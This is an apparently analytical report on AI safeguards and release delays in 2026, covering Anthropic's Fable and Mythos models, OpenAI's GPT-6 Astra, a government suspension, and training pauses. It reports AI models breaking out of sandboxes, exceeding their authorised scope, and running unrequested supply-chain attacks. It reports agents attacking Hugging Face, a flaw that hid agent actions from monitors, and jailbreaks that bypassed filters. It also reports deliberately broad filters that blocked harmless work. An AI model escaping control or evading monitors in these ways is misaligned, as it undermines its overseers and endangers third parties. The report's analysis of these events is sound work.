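#### From partners to the public in nine weeks

In April, Anthropic said that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, the company released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the cyber filters lifted, and only the Glasswing partners could use it at first. Anthropic also planned to give a few biologists separate access, with the biology and chemistry filters lifted but the cyber filters on.

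Fable's filters flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers. The less capable Claude Opus 4.8 then answers instead, and the user sees a notice. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The filter in the company's December trial had refused 0.05 percent of requests. Sessions and requests are different units, but Fable's filters restricted a much wider range of work.

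The company chose to make them this broad so that it could release Fable sooner. A precise filter takes longer to build than a crude one, because engineers have to teach it to distinguish harmless requests from similar harmful ones. In the timing model, a developer can therefore bring S forward by blocking more. This reduces the company's delay, but users whose harmless requests are blocked lose part of Fable's benefit.

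The safeguards limited biologists the most. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that its own protein designers had worked about ten times faster on parts of drug design with Mythos 5, but the general release gave other researchers little of that ability. Anthropic had some reason for caution, since it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and it was no longer sure that blocking only a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. Programmers gained much more from the release. In one early test at the payments company Stripe, Fable 5 made a change throughout a very large program in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months.

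The safeguards also required more staff and customers' cooperation. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also began requiring customers to let it keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, so that it could investigate attacks that stretch over many requests. Mowshowitz mentioned this data retention as one reason for Anthropic's poor third quarter, and the company has acknowledged that it carries "real costs" with customers. This is stronger evidence of a link between the safeguard and lost sales than Mowshowitz's remark alone, but nobody has put a figure on those losses.

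Anthropic says it released the model once the safeguards were ready, which would explain the nine-week wait. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident" in the safeguards. The staff transfers fit this explanation, but other things had changed too. Fable 5 was newer than Mythos Preview and cost customers less than half as much. Anthropic was so short of computing power that it planned to take Fable out of its subscriptions after two weeks and charge for it separately. It might not have been able to serve Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Nolan also points out that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed papers for a public share offering, which gave it a commercial reason to have its best model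 on sale. The safeguards were probably a large part of the reason for the wait, but the full nine weeks can't be attributed to them.

#### Tests of Fable's safeguards

Anthropic reported that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner tried each of 30 publicly known jailbreak methods. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief initial testing, but nobody had completed one by 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

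These results support the claim that Fable was hard to misuse, but the British result shows why who does the testing matters more than how many hours they spend. A specialist team that gets partway in a short time might succeed if given longer. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could notice an attacker and respond before much harm was done.

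#### Why the government stopped Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. A US official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Because the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, it shut off both models for every customer.

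Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

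Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and argued that the finding was minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. This is a good argument that Fable gave attackers nothing new, but it doesn't show that the filters worked as intended, because they were supposed to block the requests that the researchers got through. Anthropic said it had deliberately set the filters to block many harmless tasks too, as a safety margin, and that this bypass reached only tasks within that margin.

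The company trained another classifier, which blocked the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless programming work more often. Anthropic reported that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and public access to Fable resumed the next day.

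Security may not have been the only consideration. Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had called Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes this dispute and cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable was in "alignment" with US interests. The Amazon report explains what prompted the order, but not why a finding that Anthropic could match on much weaker models justified shutting down a product for everybody.

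The suspension complicates the reading that safeguards give permission for a release, because a developer and a government can disagree about whether the safeguards are adequate. Anthropic was satisfied with its safeguards on 9 June, but the government was not on 12 June, and they did not meet its standard until about three weeks later. Amodei had argued that AI model releases should be "blocked or reversed" if the models don't meet high safety standards. When the government reversed a release, Anthropic agreed that governments should have this power but objected that the order did not come from a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It warned that the same standard would halt almost all new releases across the industry. If that is right, safeguards can make a release possible only under a government that accepts some jailbreaks.

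Anthropic has since loosened some of the restrictions, and it allows Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, to look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5 would not do. If the first filters were broader than necessary, this change restores some of the benefit they had blocked. A model's release date therefore doesn't show when every group of users can use its abilities.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the level at which its 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would be good enough. It doesn't prohibit the company from releasing the model afterwards.

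OpenAI had little time to prepare for releasing a Critical model. *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. The company released that model on 5 February. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and it restricted internal work that didn't meet stronger controls and paused some training. It confirmed that Astra was Critical in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, and the abilities it reported closely match the definition in its framework. It began releasing Astra two days later, less than seven months after it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

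OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and software developers within days, according to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers could use the full cyber abilities. OpenAI intends to widen that access through a programme called Daybreak. As with Fable and Mythos 5, the developer gave different users access to different abilities of the same model, so programmers could use Astra before OpenAI decided who could safely have its most dangerous abilities.

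This release is consistent with the framework if the safeguards were sufficient, but outsiders cannot check that from the framework. The 2025 text left the Critical standard for OpenAI to specify later, and in August 2026 the company was rewriting the document. It therefore had to decide what a Critical model needed while it had one that was almost ready to sell. The requirement to have safeguards during development is even harder to assess. When OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, the model already existed and employees were working with it. Stronger controls introduced then could not protect the earlier stages of development, which were adequately protected only if the ordinary controls were already sufficient.

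Before Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute tested a version of the model with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software the victims rely on. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the targets were outside its task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

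The result shows how much depends on the classifiers, though not how well they work, since they were off. It also reveals the danger of an attack that no user requested. A filter on users' requests can't catch such an attack. A filter on the model's actions might, but it would have to recognise one harmful step among many ordinary ones. Limiting the cyber functions to trusted testers keeps them away from criminals but doesn't remove this danger, because a trusted tester's model could still go beyond its task.

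### What would have happened otherwise

All three releases fit the permission reading better than the claim that safeguards have no downside. Fable is the strongest case. Anthropic refused to give the public a Mythos-class model, said in advance what would change its mind, spent two months on new safeguards, and then released Fable. The restricted and public versions ran on the same underlying model, so it was the safeguards that made Anthropic willing to sell it to anyone.

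For Opus 4, the evidence is weaker because Anthropic never said it would hold the model back. Its rule would have required it to delay the release if it lacked safeguards, but it had just relaxed part of that rule. OpenAI's framework also required safeguards for Astra, and the company restricted its own work in August, but it alone decided when the safeguards were sufficient. Under enough commercial pressure, either company could have changed its requirement instead of waiting.

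The written frameworks are even harder to credit with making these releases possible. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although its framework didn't require it to. In 2019, before any such framework existed, OpenAI at first kept its language model GPT-2 from the public because it didn't know what effects easily generated text would have. Mowshowitz compares the two decisions in *Claude Mythos*. Even without a published policy, both companies had reasons to avoid a disaster, including their reputations and their staff's consciences.

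The frameworks may still have helped indirectly. Anthropic describes Fable's classifiers as an extension of the ones it already ran, and it had developed those to meet the ASL-3 standard. Without the 2025 rule on biological weapons, it might have started 2026 with less experience with classifiers and needed more than nine weeks to build one for cyberattacks. I don't think this is established, but it is the most plausible way a written policy could have sped up a release.

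A release doesn't prove that the safeguards were sufficient, because the developer may have been satisfied too soon. The outside tests found that Fable's filters were strong but could be bypassed, and the published British result for Astra was for the model without its filters. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it called the model the best-aligned it had trained, but wrote that its current methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic actions by significantly more advanced systems. It had also discovered oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do.

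## Trust, revenue and the avoidance of backlash

On the net-gain reading, a safeguard that delays one release might still save more time later. Customers might prefer a careful developer, and their money would pay for its next model. Rivals might copy the safeguard, so the careful developer wouldn't fall behind. Or the safeguard might prevent an accident that would hold up the whole industry.

### What customers pay for

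Anthropic presents itself as a safety-first company, and its sales have grown fast. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from more than 950 the year before.

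These figures show that a safety-minded developer can grow quickly, but they don't show that customers chose it for its safety. Suppose a firm buys the safety-minded developer's model because it completes 80 of 100 programming tasks and a rival's completes 60. The sale adds the same revenue whether or not the firm also valued safety. To measure how safety affects sales, researchers would have to compare sales of equally good models with different safeguards, or see how sales change when a developer changes a safeguard but keeps the same model.

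Anthropic explains its growth mostly by how useful Claude is. The prospectus for its public share offering, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), describes people who "experience Claude's value firsthand" and then press their employers to adopt it. An earlier draft, which Wang and Soni saw in September, attributes customers' usage, and therefore revenue, to new models. Customers who spent $100 a year ago now spend roughly $900. They already knew Anthropic's reputation when they signed up, so better models and more uses for them probably explain most of the increase. Trust may also have helped, for example by making a bank willing to give Claude more sensitive work.

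Total revenue is also a poor measure of what businesses want, because two customers account for about a fifth of it. The New Republic says they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. SpaceX owns xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, and seems unlikely to be buying mainly for safety.

"Trust" can also mean different things, and customers have much less reason to pay for the safeguards in written frameworks than for ordinary reliability. A bank will pay for a model that won't leak its records or delete its files, because the bank itself would suffer the damage. It gains very little when the same model refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, since that protects everybody, including the bank's competitors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how safety-minded it is. That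 pitch can work even if the buyers care only about their own data.

#### A safeguard that customers disliked

Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention for its Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the company predicted that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Customers did complain. OpenAI offers eligible customers zero retention on its most advanced models and is testing a system that would hide their requests from OpenAI even while a model processes them.

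On 23 November, Anthropic planned to introduce an early version of a replacement developed with more than 100 customers, including investment banks and law firms. Business customers must still keep their data for 30 days, but they can store it with their own cloud provider and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, it alerts the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic can't read the conversations and the customer decides what to do.

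This case is better evidence than the revenue figures, because Anthropic changed the safeguard while the same families of models stayed on sale. Customers wanted control over their data, and Anthropic spent months redesigning a safeguard that denied it to them. It also shows that a developer can sometimes make a safeguard less burdensome without abandoning it. But the new version may protect less, because Anthropic now depends on the customer to investigate, and the attacker might be one of the customer's own employees.

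Any effect on sales is hard to measure. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47 percent above the second quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its figures imply that revenue had grown by about 140 percent from the first quarter to the second. Growth therefore slowed sharply in the first full quarter of the retention rule, but such rapid growth was unlikely to continue anyway. Mowshowitz listed data retention among the reasons for the slowdown, but he too expected quality to matter most. He expected a strong fourth quarter because Claude Opus 5.5 was again clearly the best model available.

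### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. The law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in the prospectus, which also warns that the company may not achieve that purpose.

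In the September draft, Anthropic wrote that building trustworthy AI is a collective responsibility and that it believes "the market will reward it". It also described safety work as resource-intensive, with unclear returns. These statements are consistent, since a company can believe in a reward it can't yet measure. But if Anthropic had figures showing that safety increased its sales, it would have had a strong reason to show them to investors.

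Mowshowitz thinks the October filing plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, because the company wants to sound as normal as possible. If he is right, Anthropic expected investors to see safety more as a burden than as a source of income. Lawyers also make companies write cautiously in a prospectus, so the admission about returns is weak evidence that safety is unprofitable, though stronger evidence that Anthropic hasn't shown it to be profitable.

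Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion, and trading began on 19 November at $111.50. In a message that day, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). By 23 November the price had fallen to about $87.

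Investors were evidently willing to buy shares in a company that had warned them it might put other goals before profit. The share price doesn't show whether they valued that possibility, ignored it, or would have paid more without it. Investors also have little power to make the company choose differently, because the founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors.

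The money makes it easier for Anthropic to delay a model. At the end of September, before its IPO, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice the $69.8 billion due within a year under its purchase commitments and leases. But those commitments total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, so the company can afford one late model much more easily than several years of slow growth. David Hsu of the Wharton School, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety".

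### Recruits and the race to the top

In his November essay, Amodei describes how Anthropic's practices spread to its rivals. He writes that the company has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a particular responsible practice. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was why they chose Anthropic. "Almost without fail", he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. He sees similar effects, though less often, through customers and the media.

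The mechanism is plausible because skilled AI researchers are scarce and can choose between employers. But Amodei doesn't say what X is, and he has an interest in the story being believed. Mowshowitz, commenting on the essay, points out that candidates might praise X because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the company they rejected about how much X matters. He still thinks the effects are usually good. Checking Amodei's account would require knowing which practice a rival adopted, when, and whether the rival was already planning to adopt it.

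AI companies can copy each other's safety commitments quickly but take longer to carry out the inconvenient parts. One example is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. Mowshowitz praises both companies for this but reports that neither has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

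Data retention didn't spread this way, and Anthropic has since moved closer to the privacy that OpenAI offers. Recruits and customers can spread a practice they like from one company to another, but this is little help to a developer whose safeguard annoys them.

Even when developers copy each other's safeguards, the copying doesn't directly save time. If a safeguard takes two months and every developer adopts it, none falls behind its competitors for being careful, but the public still gets each model two months later. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He believes the record justifies the strategy, but he doesn't show that these sacrifices later sped up progress enough to make up for the losses.

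He also acknowledges a conflict within the strategy, because a company has more influence on its rivals if it leads them, but leading accelerates the field. He adds that the approach still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to doubt the bargain. He considers Anthropic's safety standard badly inadequate, so he sees little benefit in making others race towards both that standard and superintelligence.

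#### How the frameworks spread

Written safety frameworks are the practice Anthropic can most plausibly claim to have spread. METR counted 12 companies that had published one by early 2025.

| First framework published | Companies | Government action around that time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | The Bletchley summit was six weeks away |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | The Bletchley summit had taken place in November |
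| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | The Seoul summit began a few days later |
| Summer 2024 | Magic, Naver | Companies had promised frameworks at Seoul |
| Early 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) | The Seoul promises fell due at the Paris summit in February |

Imitation may explain the second and third frameworks, although METR was also promoting the idea across the industry, and the British government was asking leading developers for their safety policies before Bletchley. A deadline better explains most of the later companies' frameworks. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, and seven of the 12 on METR's list appeared around that date. But a summit promise has limited force, as only ten of the 16 signatories were on the list.

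Legal requirements can't explain these first versions, because California's took effect only in January 2026, though it does make a framework harder to withdraw. Anthropic may still deserve some credit for the later adoptions, since it supplied a working example that governments could ask others to follow, and Amodei had recommended it to them at Bletchley. If so, the race to the top worked partly through governments, which is a different process from rivals competing for recruits.

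One objection is that a company can copy a document without accepting any delay. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game if they wanted to. He thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too, and cites Anthropic's separate compliance framework as evidence.

Defenders can reply that even a weak document gives outsiders something to check and lawmakers something to strengthen. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He values the risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and occasionally Google because they often reveal facts that are alarming or embarrass the companies. This is a good defence of disclosure, but the number of frameworks is very weak evidence of restraint. Showing restraint would require evidence that companies delayed models because of the rules they had copied.

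### How much delay an avoided accident would justify

Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could cause public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its own business. This risk would give a developer reason to care about its rivals' safety. It would also mean that a safeguard that prevents such an incident could save the industry a long interruption.

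Some invented numbers illustrate how much delay this would justify. Let p₀ be the chance of an accident without the safeguards, p₁ the chance with them, and L the number of months an accident would cost. The safeguards save time on average if

delay < (p₀ − p₁) × L

Suppose safeguards cut the chance of an accident from 4 percent to 1 percent, and an accident would delay progress by 24 months. The safeguards then save 0.03 × 24 = 0.72 months on average, or about three weeks. If speed were the only concern, they would justify delaying a release by two weeks but not by two months. If an accident would stop the industry for ten years, they would justify a delay of up to 3.6 months. This calculation leaves out the people an accident might kill, and preventing those deaths may be a much better reason to wait.

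It also assumes that only one developer can cause the accident. Suppose instead that five developers each have an independent 4 percent chance of an accident, and that the first accident stops all of them for 24 months.

| Who adopts the safeguards | Chance of at least one accident | Average time lost to accidents | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18.5% | 4.4 months | None |
| One developer | 15.9% | 3.8 months | 0.6 months |
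| All five | 4.9% | 1.2 months | 3.3 months |

If the safeguards take two months, a developer that adopts them alone loses two months and saves 0.6, a net loss of 1.4 months. Its four rivals also save 0.6 months, without any delay. If all five adopt them, each loses two months and saves 3.3, a net gain of 1.3 months. This difference is the best argument for trying to start a race to the top, but it also means that a company acting alone can't rely on the net-gain reading to justify its delay.

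A company may also consider only part of the damage an accident could cause. According to CBS News, Anthropic warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Without insurance, the company would pay for much of the damage itself, which gives it a strong reason to prevent accidents. But it can't pay more than it owns, and the victims would bear the rest. A developer that considered only its own finances would therefore spend less on preventing a very large accident than the public would want.

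### Nuclear power as a precedent

The 24 months in the example depend on the idea that a bad accident can halt a technology. Orders for American nuclear reactors had collapsed long before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, which people often say halted nuclear power in the US. US utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

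Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, while construction costs and interest rates were rising. Safety rules became stricter during the 1970s and added to the costs. The industry's decline is therefore poor evidence that avoiding an accident would have kept it growing. If anything, it shows that safety requirements can contribute to a slowdown even without a disaster.

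After the accident, regulators stopped issuing operating licences for months and ordered changes to plants already under construction, which delayed them and made them more expensive. The accident may also have discouraged utilities from ordering again when conditions improved. These effects could easily add up to a delay of more than 24 months for some plants, although the accident doesn't explain the fall in orders before it.

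The 2011 accident at Fukushima supports the backlash argument better. Japan shut down all of its more than 50 reactors within about 14 months, and none ran from September 2013 to August 2015. Germany, though on another continent, closed eight reactors soon after the accident and brought forward its exit from nuclear power. Other countries continued to build reactors. So an accident can stop an industry for years, as Anthropic fears in its prospectus, but how long the stoppage lasts depends heavily on the country and on what people thought of the technology beforehand.

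### What followed the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models broke into the systems of real organisations, most prominently when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. The response in the United States had been fairly mild by late November, which suggests that a serious incident is not always enough to cause sweeping regulation. In September, the White House and six companies signed a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence that encourages outside scrutiny. The US and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. California sued OpenAI, and that case could eventually impose real costs.

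In November Amodei was still proposing what federal legislation on frontier AI should contain, including risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. So far, some of the demand for stricter rules has come from the companies that were expected to fear them. The fear may still be reasonable, since a company that welcomes rules it helps to write may dread those a government would write in a panic.

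The US government suspended Claude Fable 5 for 18 days in June, before the Hugging Face attack and without waiting for an accident. Anthropic had delayed the model to build its filters, but in this case its caution didn't protect it from government intervention.

These events do not support a figure as high as 24 months, but they are a weak test of it. The known incidents were mostly intrusions into computer systems, and voters may react very differently if an AI system helps to kill thousands of people. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely that is or how long the backlash would last, and both affect how much delay from safeguards could be justified on speed alone.

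## When safety concerns stopped work

The no-delay reading is wrong if even one release or training run had to wait for a safeguard. Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped or postponed work over safety concerns at least 12 times since 2022, including ten times in 2026, so safeguards have not always been ready in time. It is less clear whether the written frameworks caused these halts and how much the halts slowed progress.

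### Two early delays at Anthropic

In 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company wasn't sure how safe such new technology was and didn't want to be the one to start a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences", because Anthropic arguably could have had the success that ChatGPT had.

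No developer had a written framework at the time, so this was purely a decision by managers. It only partly fits the timing model, because better safety tests could have settled the doubts about the AI model, but no safeguard would have removed the worry about starting a race.

The second delay was much shorter. In February 2025, days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff warned Amodei that people might be able to use the model to make biological weapons. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the testers offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours, and that Amodei told them they wouldn't do a good job that way. After almost a week, the testers and outside biosecurity experts concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little late. Amodei called the delay "painful", since competitors were rushing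 out their own models and he was about to close an investment round worth billions.

In this case the RSP did affect what happened, because it set the level of ability that staff tested for. The model was below that threshold, so the company lost a few days to testing but did not have to spend time building safeguards.

### Failures that OpenAI's tests had missed

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI let some employees use a model it had trained to work alone for very long periods. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model kept looking for ways around its restrictions when earlier models would have given up. In one case, it broke out of its closed environment to publish results it was allowed to post only on an internal channel.

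OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a job instead of single actions. It then restored limited access. The company didn't say how long the pause lasted, but wrote on 20 July that the model had been back in use for several weeks.

OpenAI concluded from the episode that releasing a model gradually is valuable, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. That is fair, and the pause probably prevented worse problems. But the conclusion is also a problem for any framework in which a developer tests first and then decides. The existing tests had missed these failures, so the company believed that S in the timing model had already passed, and it learned that its safeguards were inadequate only after people had started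 using the AI model.

The new safeguards also covered too little. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which the company published in August, its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later conceded that its monitoring had concentrated on internal use and large training runs and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

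### OpenAI's August pause

In response to the attack, OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a larger halt. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller runs and gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. On 28 August it restarted a large run under new security requirements, according to JOPR's *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* (2026).

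OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune also cites the framework's commitment to pause at the Critical threshold, which makes the halt sound like an if-then commitment being carried out.

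OpenAI's two-week pause apparently began before the company formally concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, so that conclusion probably did not prompt the pause. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August, which suggests that it began no later than 4 August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company reached its conclusion the night before. Early test results may still have contributed to the pause.

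The restrictions on Astra itself are a much clearer case. They follow from the framework's rule on developing Critical models, which dates from the first version. That version allowed OpenAI to develop a model further only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "high" or below. After the finding, OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, and applied its strictest security rules to all work on it. On 18 August, a significant number of these workloads were still waiting to move to environments that met the new standard.

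The wait might have been shorter if OpenAI had settled that standard in 2025, when *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out the gap. OpenAI had about 16 months from then until one of its models reached Critical, but at least some of the work required for a restart began only after the model existed.

### More halts in August and September

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic discovered that its own models had also broken into real organisations' systems during evaluations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic says more specifically that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated tasks that models practise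 on during reinforcement learning).

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. Six months later it paused, although it no longer had a rule that would have forced it to.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

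The second pause came only 33 days after OpenAI had described its stronger isolation of research environments, which suggests that its decision to restart a large training run in August was premature. It is hard to judge from outside whether the company was right to be satisfied in October. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched everything that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

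OpenAI also dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised. A capability test can easily miss this problem, because it measures what a model can do rather than what it does unasked.

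### Anthropic's delay of its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from data. The company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment before it trained a more capable system, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

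Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Both measures were still in force at the beginning of December. Anthropic is testing a third measure. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making later ones more capable, though safety and security research are exempt.

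In the meantime, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues. Amodei acknowledges that this will make up for only part of the lost time (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)).

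Six weeks is only a rough guide to how late the next model will be. Researchers may reduce the delay by finding improvements during the wait that make the training run shorter or more productive. But people who have moved to security work can't prepare the run, and the new restricted computing clusters may slow their former colleagues.

### What set the halts off

The table lists the 12 halts, including the Mythos delay described earlier. It leaves out the 18 days in June when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline, because the US government ordered that shutdown.

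| When | What stopped | For how long | Trigger | Did a framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic: release of the first Claude | About 6 months | Doubts about safety; fear of starting a race | No framework existed |
| February 2025 | Anthropic: release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Days | Possible help with biological weapons | It guided the testing; the model was below the threshold |
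| February to June 2026 | Anthropic: general release of Mythos-class models | About 4 months | Cyber capabilities | No |
| First half of 2026 | OpenAI: internal use of a long-horizon model | Not stated | The model got round its restrictions | OpenAI cited the failures |
| July 2026 | OpenAI: research runs with code or internet tools | Varied | Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI cited the attack |
| By August 2026 | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for release, and its largest planned run | 2 weeks; large run restarted 28 August | The attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Partly |
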